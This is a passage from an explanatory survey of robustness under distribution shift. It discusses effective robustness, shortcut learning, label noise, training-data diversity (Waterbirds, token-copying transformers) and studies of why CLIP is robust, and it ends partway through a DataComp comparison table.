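Positive effective robustness is therefore not enough reason to prefer a model. Suppose a new training method lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 70% on the original test and from 68% to 62% on the new data. The baseline for 70% is 57%, so effective robustness rises from 0 to +5 points even though accuracy on the new data falls by 6. Taori and colleagues call the change in accuracy on the new data relative robustness, and argue that a useful method should improve both measures. Networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately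 harmful changes to an image showed a similar pattern. On a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, but the average relative robustness for ResNet-50 models was −8.5 points.

Most of the methods that Taori and colleagues tested had little or no effective robustness on tests like ImageNetV2. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, and their gains were small. One of the best lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the line predicted a loss of 8.6. Effective robustness to artificially corrupted images was only weakly related to effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24 among models with special training or extra data.

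The measure is harder to interpret when models have different training data. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10's classes without training them on CIFAR-10. These networks lay above the usual line, as expected, because neither the old nor the new CIFAR-10 test set came from their training distribution. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) compare models with widely different training sets and mainly use average accuracy over several shifted test sets instead. The average is easier to interpret, though they concede that it can hide large differences between the tests.

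### When the line breaks

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data does not hold on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue samples in which a model must detect breast cancer that has spread. The test samples come from a hospital absent from the training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from the new one.

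Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93. Their theory suggests why the form of the shift matters. They prove that an almost exact line appears for linear classifiers in a simple setting where the data shift in a random direction, unrelated to anything the classifiers have learned. In a space with many dimensions, such a shift has almost no component along any particular classifier's weights. But a shift that reverses a spurious cue lowers accuracy most for the classifiers that rely most on that cue.

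The cows and camels show how the line can even slope downwards. In the original version of that example, shape was right 90% of the time and background 95%. Suppose several models follow the background in a share *p* of the photographs where the two cues disagree, and the shape in the rest. Their accuracies are then:

original photographs: 90 + 5*p*

zoo photographs: 90 − 40*p*

For every point by which one model beats another on the original test, it scores eight points lower at the zoo. If the models differed only in how well they recognised shapes, the better ones would score higher in both places. So whether a higher score on the original test goes with a higher or lower score on new data depends on how the models differ as well as on the data.

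### Inverse correlations in real data

In a large study of image models, Wenzel and colleagues reported no case where higher held-out accuracy went with lower accuracy on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) suspected that the choice of models had hidden such cases. They took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and produced 1,000 models by retraining the last layer of each, varying the seed and the number of passes through the data (one to ten).

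For nearly all of the ten networks, the versions with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. The pattern was easy to miss because accuracy on the familiar hospitals varied very little. It became much clearer when the researchers trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty that pushed them to use different features. Among these models, accuracy on the new hospital rose with accuracy on the familiar ones up to a point, then fell.

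Teney and colleagues then plotted only the ordinary models that had made ten passes, with all ten networks on the same graph. The downward slopes disappeared, and the points formed a vertical band similar to the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Studies that keep only fully trained models with the best held-out scores cannot find this trade-off, because they discard the models that would show it.

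The researchers also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds and a collection of scientific papers from different years. On those two, stopping training when the held-out score peaked missed the point where accuracy on new data was highest. Teney and colleagues cannot say how common such cases are, but they expect them when the shift is large enough to make a useful cue misleading. When the shift is mild, as with ImageNetV2, they expect the usual pattern, in which accuracy on new data rises with the held-out score.

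A similar trade-off appears in newer vision-language models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about images with misleading spurious cues. As the training set covered more kinds of cue, both models improved on misleading examples with cues not seen in training, but got worse on ordinary examples.

### Noisy labels can reverse the line

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified wrong labels as another factor. They used satellite photographs in which the region of the world was spuriously linked to the label, applied random label noise with a probability of 0.5, and trained more than 400 models. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on new data. The correlation was positive without the noise, and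 it remained positive but weaker when early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller network kept the models from fitting all the noisy labels.

A model can only fit a wrong label by using some incidental detail of that example. Each such detail may get only a small weight, but their effects can add up when new data shift many of them at once. Suppose a linear model gives 100 irrelevant features a weight of 0.05 each, and the new data shift each feature by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the correct answer's score. The score falls by 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is enough to overturn a correct answer with a score of 2.

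More data can therefore make matters worse, because at a fixed rate of label noise, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with a linear model, larger noisy datasets raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on new data. The satellite experiment used far more noise than a carefully labelled dataset would have, and on coloured digits the correlation turned negative only at the higher noise levels. The result shows a risk in fitting bad labels completely, but it isn't evidence that ordinary label errors usually make the correlation negative.

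Engineers often have no labels for the new data and must estimate accuracy from signs such as how often different models agree. If several models share a shortcut, they can agree and all be wrong. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current estimation methods fail on datasets whose subgroups involve a strong spurious correlation. In a follow-up on subgroups without a strong spurious correlation, five methods ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

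### Why accuracy can fall without a shortcut

Accuracy may fall because the new examples are harder. Recht and colleagues made two further versions of ImageNetV2 from the same pool of correctly labelled Flickr photographs. One used the ten images per class that workers had selected most often, and average accuracy on it was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. On the version that matched the original test's selection frequencies, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower.

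*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching was flawed. About ten workers had judged each image, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. In a hypothetical example, 90% of workers would select a clear image and 60% would select an unclear one, and 80% of ImageNet's images are clear but only 30% of the Flickr candidates are. Among images that eight out of ten workers selected, the true selection frequency would average 86% for those from ImageNet and 72% for those from Flickr, because the Flickr images are more likely to be unclear ones that scored well by chance.

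Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers about each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new images were less clear. After correcting for this, about 3.6 (±1.5) points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. This is the best-known drop in image classification, and most of it seems to come from how the researchers selected the new images. However, Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets, so the extra difficulty may affect models more than people.

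A change in how common each class is can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 95% of healthy patients and 60% of sick ones. In a population with 10% sick patients, its accuracy is 91.5%. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, it is 77.5%, although the model recognises each group as well as before. Reporting accuracy separately for each class shows that performance within each class has not changed.

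Sometimes a model still ranks new examples well, but its decision threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose its scores average −1.5 for healthy patients and +1.5 for sick ones, both with a standard deviation of 1, and it classifies patients who score above 0 as sick. With equal numbers of healthy and sick patients, its accuracy is 93%. If a new scanner raises every score by 1.5, the model wrongly flags half the healthy patients and its accuracy falls to 75%. Moving the threshold to 1.5 restores it to 93%. DistilBERT's failure on new topics in the fake-news experiment was partly due to a misplaced threshold.

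However, a model with a misplaced threshold may still have learned a shortcut. The scanner could have raised the scores because the model responds to image brightness. In that case, a new threshold would fix the results for that scanner, but the model would still depend on brightness when used with the next one.

Evidence for a shortcut has to come from the pattern of errors. At the zoo, a model that uses only the background gets every cow on grass right and every cow on sand wrong, whereas blurrier photographs would lower accuracy on both. A gap between the two groups is not conclusive, because the cows on sand might be farther from the camera. Pasting the same cow onto both backgrounds rules this out, so if the answer changes, the model is using the background.

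## How varied training data removes a shortcut

Testing a trained model on pictures of the same cow pasted onto grass and sand shows whether it uses the background. Adding such pictures to the training set can also change which rule the model learns. The cow and camel example shows how many pictures this takes.

### When the animal becomes the better guide

In the original photographs, the background indicated the right label 95% of the time and the animal's shape 90% of the time, so the most accurate rule used only the background. Suppose the engineers replace a share *s* of the training photographs with pictures from the zoo, where the background has nothing to do with the label and is right half the time. The background's overall reliability becomes:

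0.95 × (1 − *s*) + 0.50 × *s* = 0.95 − 0.45*s*

The shape is right 90% of the time in both kinds of photograph, so once *s* exceeds 0.05/0.45, or about 11%, the most accurate rule follows the shape in every photograph. When *s* is 10%, the background rule is still slightly more accurate, at 90.5%.

Photographs that reverse the usual backgrounds have a stronger effect. If the engineers add pictures in which 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the background's reliability is 0.95 − 0.90*s*. It drops below 90% once *s* exceeds 5.6%, so they need only half as many photographs.

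A model that gives probabilities does not drop the background at the threshold. The shape always contributes 2.20 to the log-odds, while the background's contribution shrinks gradually as the share of zoo photographs grows:

| Share of zoo photographs | Background's reliability | Background's contribution to the log-odds | Probability that a cow-shaped animal on sand is a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | ±2.94 | 32% |
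| 10% | 90.5% | ±2.25 | 49% |
| 20% | 86% | ±1.82 | 59% |
| 50% | 72.5% | ±0.97 | 77% |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 90% |

The background stops contributing only when its reliability is 50%. This requires a training set made up entirely of zoo photographs, or one in which half the photographs are reversed. If more than half were reversed, the model would start to treat sand as a sign of a cow.

The weight the model still gives the background matters because the evidence from an animal's shape varies in strength in real photographs. When a fifth of the training photographs come from the zoo, sand still favours "camel" by about 6 to 1. If a cow on sand is half hidden and its visible outline favours "cow" by only 3 to 1, the model will answer "camel". The model is also underconfident at the zoo, where a cow-shaped animal on sand is a cow 90% of the time but the model gives a probability of 59%.

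The 11% threshold also assumes unlimited data. With 12% zoo photographs, the shape rule's expected lead is 0.4 percentage points. In a training set of 10,000 photographs, the background rule would come out ahead by chance about one time in six. Engineers who want a reliable result need well over 11% zoo photographs.

### Why more of the same does not help

In the formula, the background's reliability depends on the share of zoo photographs, not on the size of the dataset. Collecting more photographs from the original source therefore raises the number of zoo photographs needed to reach the threshold. Engineers with 10,000 original photographs would have to add 1,250 from the zoo, and engineers with a million would have to add 125,000.

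Many kinds of variety also leave the share unchanged. If the engineers photographed more breeds of cow, used more cameras and visited meadows in twenty countries, the background would still match the label 95% of the time. These pictures may well help the model recognise cows in other ways. But to make the background a worse guide than the shape, the new pictures have to break the correlation between background and label by showing cows on sand and camels on grass.

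### The same structure in Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset with exactly this kind of correlation. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. There are 4,795 training images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land. The other three group sizes follow approximately from the 95% rule:

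| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | About 3,500 | About 180 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | About 1,060 |

The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on these images in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, which is only 1.2% for waterbirds on land, so misclassifying 40% of them lowers the average by about half a percentage point.

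In one respect, Waterbirds should be easier than the cows and camels. The species determines the label, so a rule that uses only the bird could in principle score 100%, while a rule that uses only the background would score 95%. The network still makes many mistakes that a background rule would make, so the cause must lie in how it learns. The earlier results on easy cues and memorised exceptions suggest an explanation.

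Two measurements fit this explanation. After one pass through the training images, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to the 95% and 0% that a rule using only the background would score. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but only 60.0% of new images from the worst group. By then it had evidently learned something about the birds, and it had also memorised exceptions.

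The threshold in the worked example is therefore a minimum. The intended rule becomes the best one available at that point, but the network may need many more exceptions to learn it. Engineers can also make better use of the exceptions they have. When Sagawa and colleagues showed the network all four groups equally often, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.7% to 88.0% in tuned runs, though the same step did not help on MultiNLI.

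A comparison with CelebA suggests that a larger training set does little by itself to remove a shortcut. CelebA's hair-colour task has 162,770 training images, 34 times as many as Waterbirds, including 1,387 of blond men, yet worst-group accuracy after ordinary training was only 41.1%. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the images of blond men were evidently too few among so many typical ones.

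### More variety in the same amount of data

Collecting more varied data usually means collecting more data, so an improvement could come from the variety or the added quantity. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the training set the same size and changing only its composition.

In *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) varied the training data for classifiers that distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. Such a classifier can learn the style of particular language models, which will not help it with text from a different one. Each training set contained 12,000 texts, divided evenly among two, three, four or five families of language models. The researchers then tested the classifiers on text from a family absent from training, either OPT or FLAN-T5. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score about 50%, because the data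 contains equal numbers of human and AI texts.

| Classifier | OPT: two families | OPT: five families | FLAN-T5: two families | FLAN-T5: five families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.8 | 78.1 | 51.2 | 58.1 |
| IT:CLUST | 69.4 | 68.4 | 53.1 | 53.6 |
| PECOLA | 70.1 | 81.1 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| SCRN | 69.2 | 76.1 | 53.6 | 57.8 |
| Pu and colleagues' method | 73.1 | 83.2 | 54.7 | 64.5 |

Four of the five classifiers improved on both tests, by between 4 and 11 points. This is good evidence that more varied training data can help even when the amount of data stays the same. A feature found in only one family can identify up to half the AI texts in training when there are two families, but only a fifth when there are five. Training on five families therefore makes a classifier more likely to use features that the families share.

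The classifiers still made many errors. BERT was barely better than guessing on FLAN-T5 texts after training on two families, and it got 42% of them wrong after training on five. Even the best classifier got more than a third wrong. IT:CLUST, which first groups the texts into clusters and learns to predict the cluster, gained nothing from the extra families.

Pu and colleagues kept the number of training texts constant, so their experiment cannot support their conclusion that diversity matters more than volume. In their main comparison, which used six training families and was not limited to 12,000 texts, BERT reached 82.1% on OPT and their own method reached 89.1%. Either the extra texts or the extra family could explain the further gain. A larger selection of families is also more likely to include one that resembles the test family, so the classifier may score higher simply because the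 test texts are similar in style to some of its training texts.

They also report that their method's lead over BERT on OPT grew from 0.3 to 5.1 points as the number of families rose. By then, however, PECOLA had replaced BERT as the strongest competitor, and the lead over PECOLA was 2.1 points.

Robot training gives a similar result outside classification. *EgoVerse* (2026) uses recordings of people folding clothes and placing a cup on a saucer, made by 16 people in 16 places. With the total fixed at eight hours, models trained on recordings from more places consistently had lower prediction error on both tasks. Varying the people also helped, but varying the places improved generalisation most reliably. These tests compared predictions with recorded data and did not measure how often a robot would complete the tasks.

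*Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2025) varied how many ways a robot's vision system saw the same scene, such as from a new camera angle or in different lighting. This is similar to photographing one cow on several backgrounds. With 10,000 simulated environments, raising the number of variations per scene from 5 to 20 increased the robot's success from unfamiliar camera angles from 38% to 48%. Raising the number of environments from 100 to 10,000, with ten variations each, increased it from 27% to 43%. Both changes also added images, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of more data, but four times as many variations added 10 percentage points, compared with 16 for a hundred times as many environments.

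Variety can also mean more values of each property. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested vision models on combinations of properties that were missing from training, using datasets of simple shapes and coloured digits. Accuracy rose with the number of values, even when the number of combinations containing each value stayed the same. For example, if each shape appears in two colours and each colour on two shapes, training covers 8 of the 16 possible combinations of four shapes and four colours, but only 20 of the 100 combinations of ten shapes and ten colours. The result suggests that a model trained on a smaller share of the possible combinations can do better on new ones if it has seen more values of each property.

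Adding training conditions can raise accuracy under some new conditions and lower it under others. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of driving models, found that training under two sets of conditions instead of one raised accuracy in an unfamiliar urban setting from 60.6% to 70.1%. With three sets, accuracy under another unfamiliar condition fell from 99.1% to 94.1%.

### Two ways to copy a token

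Adding cows on sand makes the background a less reliable guide. Variety can also remove a shortcut that stays perfectly reliable throughout training. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses such a case mathematically, using a small version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention mechanism gives each token a weight and draws most heavily on the tokens with the largest weights.

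In their task, a special trigger token appears twice in each sequence. The model must predict the token after the second trigger, and the answer is always the token that followed the first. The rest of the sequence is random filler. In training, there is always as much filler before the first trigger as between the answer and the second trigger. With three filler tokens in each gap, for example, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9.

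The network can solve this by position or by content. A positional rule for this example is "at position 9, copy the token at position 5". In general, if the second trigger is at position *T*, the answer is at position (*T* + 1)/2. The content rule is to find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Researchers call an attention mechanism that does this an induction head.

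Both rules are right on every training sequence, so they would also get the same score on a held-out test. They differ when the gaps are unequal. If there are two filler tokens before the first trigger and four after its answer, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is now at position 4. The positional rule copies a random filler token from position 5, while the content rule still copies the answer.

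### Why the range of gaps matters

The network in this analysis represents each position separately, so it can't learn "copy from halfway" as a single rule. It has to learn one link for gaps of three tokens (from position 9 to position 5), another for gaps of ten (from position 23 to position 12), and so on. A sequence with gaps of three strengthens only the first of these links, whereas all sequences with a given trigger strengthen the same content link, whatever their gaps.

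Long sequences have less influence than short ones. At the start of training, the network spreads its attention evenly, so each token in a sequence of length *T* receives a weight of 1/*T*. Since *T* is roughly twice the gap, a gap of length *ℓ* contributes in proportion to 1/*ℓ*. Let *q*(*ℓ*) be the share of training sequences with gaps of length *ℓ*. The strongest positional link then grows in proportion to the largest value of *q*(*ℓ*)/*ℓ*, and the content link in proportion to the sum of all these values. Kawata and colleagues call the ratio of the two the max-sum ratio:

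R = (largest value of *q*(*ℓ*)/*ℓ*) / (sum of *q*(*ℓ*)/*ℓ* over all gap lengths)

If every sequence has the same gap, the sum has only one term and R is 1. If the gaps range from 10 to 19 and are equally common, each has a share of 0.1. The largest term is 0.1/10 = 0.0100 and the sum is 0.0719, so R is 0.14. A lower R means more effective variety, and the number of different gaps is only part of it:

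| Gaps in the training sequences | R |
|---|---|
| One length only | 1 |
| 1 to 10, equally common | 0.34 |
| 10 to 19, equally common | 0.14 |
| 1 to 10, with longer gaps proportionally more common | 0.10 |

The last three rows all have ten different gaps. When gaps of 1 to 10 are equally common, the shortest gap has far more influence than the others, and its positional link grows strong. In the last row, a gap of 10 is ten times as common as a gap of 1, which makes all ten positional links equally strong and gives R the lowest value possible with ten gaps.

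### The theorem and its limits

The number of different trigger tokens also matters, because the network has to learn a separate content link for each one. With *N* equally common triggers, each link receives only 1/*N* of the total, so the outcome depends on how R compares with 1/*N*.

Kawata and colleagues proved that R has two thresholds, both proportional to 1/*N* up to constant factors. If R is below the lower threshold, the trained network is correct on every arrangement of gaps that fits within its maximum length. If R is above the upper threshold, it fails on some arrangements. The theorem does not cover values in between. A second version, for a finite number of training sequences, gives the same result with high probability if the sample is large enough.

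As a rough illustration, take gaps of 10 to 19 and ignore the constant factors. With two triggers, the strongest positional link is 0.14 × 2 = 0.28 times as strong as a content link, which favours the content rule. With twenty triggers, it is 2.8 times as strong, so the classifier learns the shortcut even though the gaps are just as varied.

The theorem also implies that some ways of adding variety are very inefficient. Suppose the engineers need an R of 0.1 or less and make all gaps equally common. They must include every length up to 12,367 if the shortest gap is 1, but only the lengths from 10 to 26 if the shortest is 10. However, longer sequences take more compute to process. Kawata and colleagues found that, for a given number of triggers, the distribution in the last row of the table needs the least compute per sequence. It has as many different gaps as there are triggers, with longer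 gaps proportionally more common.

The proof depends on several simplifications. The network has a single layer. Training starts with its two weight matrices at zero and takes one large gradient step for each, instead of many small steps that update all the weights together. The input at each position includes the identity of the previous token. A normal transformer typically needs a first layer to retrieve this information before a second layer can use it, so the simplified network starts with part of the content rule built in.

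In the researchers' experiments on the single-layer network with two triggers, training only with gaps of 3 produced a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a weak content link. With gaps of 3 to 8, the positional links were weaker and the content link dominated. Across many ranges of gaps, accuracy on sequences with unequal gaps tended to rise as the longest gap increased. The wrong answers were often the tokens a positional rule would have copied, and these errors became rarer as the range widened. More triggers made the content rule harder to learn, as the theorem predicts.

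They then trained a more realistic network, with three layers and a standard optimiser that adjusted all the weights together. It followed the same pattern, but the change from one rule to the other was more gradual. This makes it less likely that the simplifications caused the effect, although the task was still artificial and used only 32 different tokens.

The effect depends on how the network represents position. If a network could learn "copy from halfway" as a single rule, every training sequence would strengthen that rule, and a wider range of gaps might not help. Kawata and colleagues leave other ways of representing position to future work.

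### A larger vocabulary

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found a similar effect in a 12-layer transformer trained in the ordinary way. Each input began with a three-token example of either the pattern ABA, where the third token repeats the first, or ABB, where it repeats the second. Two new tokens followed, and the network had to copy one of them to complete the same pattern.

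The researchers kept the training set at 2,000,000 inputs and varied the number of different tokens in it from 50 to 10,000. To find out whether the network represented the pattern independently of the tokens, they measured the average difference in its internal activity between ABA and ABB inputs. They then added this difference to the activity for a new ABA input, or subtracted it for an ABB input. The answer switched to the one that fits the other pattern in 0% of cases with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more.

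The networks with 100 tokens had a low switching rate but still completed the patterns correctly on new inputs, so they had some other method that worked. A further experiment showed when such a method leads to errors. In training, half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B. The identity of the third token was therefore enough to determine the pattern, and the network could learn to use it to choose which of the two new tokens to copy. In the test, the researchers swapped the roles of the two halves.

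Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens scored almost perfectly on inputs like those in training but failed when the roles were swapped. Networks with a much larger vocabulary did well on both, even though the shortcut had always worked in training. The explanation may be the same as for the positional links: the shortcut requires the network to learn each token's role separately, while comparing tokens works for all of them. With 5,000,000 training inputs, each token appeared in the third position about 50,000 times when there were 100 tokens, but only about 500 times when there were 10,000.

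Variety can help or hurt, depending on which rule the network has to learn piece by piece. In the pattern task, extra tokens divide the training signal for the shortcut, but in the network of Kawata and colleagues, extra trigger tokens divide the signal for the content rule, which made the intended rule harder to learn.

Adding patterns had a similar effect to adding tokens. With 100 tokens, the switching rate rose from 5% to 95% when Li and Webb used ten patterns instead of two. Vocabulary size affected a plain network without attention in much the same way. In this task, a small vocabulary delayed the general representation but did not prevent it. The networks with 50 or 100 tokens also developed it if training continued long after they had reached high accuracy.

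### When more data makes a narrow model narrower

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested the effect of adding training data without adding variety. They trained a transformer on many small prediction problems. In each one, a hidden list of eight numbers determined how inputs related to outputs. The transformer saw up to 16 examples with noisy outputs and had to predict the next output.

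The network could again succeed in two ways. It could memorise the hidden lists from training and work out which one best matched the examples, or it could estimate the list from the examples using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works just as well on new lists. Memorising gives the lowest possible error on the training lists, so it would score best on a held-out test that used the same lists, much as the background rule scored well on the original photographs.

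With up to about 64 different lists, the network behaved as if it had memorised them, and it did badly on new ones. As the number of lists grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then increased the amount of training data without adding any lists. This improved the network's performance on new lists only when the number of training lists was above a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768. With fewer lists, the extra data moved the network further towards memorising and made it worse on new ones.

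The threshold depends on the network and task. It was between 2,048 and 4,096 lists for a smaller network, and it rose with the number of values in each list. The researchers point out that it is unclear how to count the tasks in ordinary text, so the result does not provide a target for training a language model.

The spread of the training problems can matter as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each hidden list as a direction in space and limits the training problems to directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. Networks began to solve problems outside that region once the angle reached about 120°. On an ordinary globe, a region that wide would cover three-quarters of the surface. The threshold was about the same for networks with two, three and ten layers.

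## Whether the data or the learner decides robustness

In the token-copying experiments, training the same network on more varied sequences changed the rule it learned. Many researchers claim more broadly that training data matters more for robustness than the learner (the architecture, loss, optimiser and regularisation). A fair test has to change either the data or the learner and hold the other fixed, which is difficult in practice because a new kind of model usually comes with a new dataset.

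### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, is the best-known case. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on captioned pictures from the web. Its contrastive loss pushes the two networks to represent a picture and its own caption similarly, and mismatched pairs differently. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and picking the closest match.

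Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP loses about 6. CLIP differed from earlier models in at least five ways that could explain its smaller drop: the number of training images (400 million), the source of those images, the use of captions instead of labels, the text prompts at test time and the contrastive loss. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined each of these in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

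To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers needed images that had both captions and labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training images. They trained a CLIP model on the images and this text, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network, a ResNet-50, on the images and labels. The CLIP model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and the classifier 48.7%. On the shifted tests, both followed roughly the same accuracy line, and neither came close to the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP model with OpenAI's text network, already trained on 400 million captions, raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

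They also tried the reverse, removing the captions from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce extra robustness. They started with a vision transformer (a network that applies attention to patches of an image) that had learned from the pictures alone by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Both models therefore kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted tests.

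Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone gave little or no effective robustness. The wording of the prompts affected effective robustness only when accuracy fell, and random guessing can have the same effect. A model that scores 80% on the standard test and 68% on the shifted test is exactly on the invented baseline used earlier. If it answers half the questions at random, its scores fall to about 40% and 34%. The baseline for 40% is 24%, so the model gains 10 points of effective robustness.

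Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images by citing earlier experiments, in which training on random subsets of a dataset moved models along the accuracy line but not off it. The remaining explanation was the source of the images, so they concluded that CLIP's more diverse training distribution was the main cause of its robustness.

The evidence against captions and the contrastive loss as sources of robustness is good, but the models in these experiments were much less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP. Feuer and colleagues ran a similar comparison with only 100 classes, which makes high accuracy possible with less data. The caption-based loss did not improve robustness at any size they tried. A ResNet-50 trained as an ordinary classifier on 2.4 million images roughly matched a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million, in held-out accuracy and in average accuracy on shifted tests.

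The evidence that diversity is the cause is weaker. Fang and colleagues compared whole datasets, which differ in many ways, and did not vary diversity on its own. CLIP might have learned something general about objects from the web images, or those images might have included pictures like the ones in the tests.

### Has CLIP already seen the test?

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the second explanation in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. Several standard tests ask a model to recognise sketches, paintings and clip art, which the researchers call renditions. Renditions are common on the web but unfamiliar to a model trained on ImageNet, which the researchers estimate is about 89% photographs.

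An earlier study removed training images that closely resembled the test images and found that CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions, so a model that had never seen a particular sketch of a dog could still have learned from millions of other drawings.

The researchers labelled 19,000 images by hand and used them to build classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They applied these to LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and kept only the images classified with the highest confidence. This gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They trained the same CLIP architecture from scratch on different sets of 57 million images and tested it on standard benchmarks from which they had removed images of the wrong kind. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

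| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them was less than half what it was after training on the random web sample. The gap was about the same at every training-set size from 4 million to 57 million images. The 17.8% accuracy without renditions may be slightly too high, because the classifier that selected the photographs was wrong on about 2% of its validation images. At that rate, about a million images in the set would not be photographs.

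Only the data changed in this experiment, which strengthens the case that robustness depends on the data rather than the learner. But the result undermines the idea that training on varied photographs teaches a model to recognise objects in any style, since much of CLIP's apparent robustness on renditions came from having seen similar images in training.

On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of difficult photographs, the model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as models trained on the full web collection, so familiarity with renditions does not explain CLIP's results on new photographs. Photographs also helped a little with renditions, since models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

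### The same network with different images

Researchers can also change the training images to remove a particular cue. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, did this for surface texture, such as fur or skin. They first made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

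The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This keeps most of the object's outline, but the texture no longer indicates the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time, with no change to its architecture. The next table shows the percentage of images for which the correct label was among each network's five best guesses.

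| Training images | Ordinary test images | Repainted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 16.4 |
| Repainted | 82.6 | 79.0 |

The network trained on repainted images also worked fairly well on ordinary photographs, but the one trained on ordinary photographs failed on repainted images. The network trained on repainted images was also more accurate under nearly all the distortions the researchers tried, such as noise and reduced contrast, though not under blurring. None of these distortions had appeared in training.

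Removing texture also removed useful information. Accuracy on ordinary photographs, counting only the network's best guess, fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones raised it to 76.7%. Brochu (2019), in *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods*, reproduced the approach on four datasets and added another training technique. The networks became more robust and relied more on shape, but were no more accurate.

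In *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), unlike in the usual benchmark, participants choose the training data, and the organisers fix the network, the training code and the number of examples the model processes. Participants can select from a pool of 12.8 billion captioned web images, and the organisers have removed near-duplicates of the test images from this pool. The comparison below is for CLIP models, none of which trained on ImageNet's labels.

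| Training data | Image–caption pairs | Image network | Training compute | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | ViT-L/14 | 1× | 73.1 |
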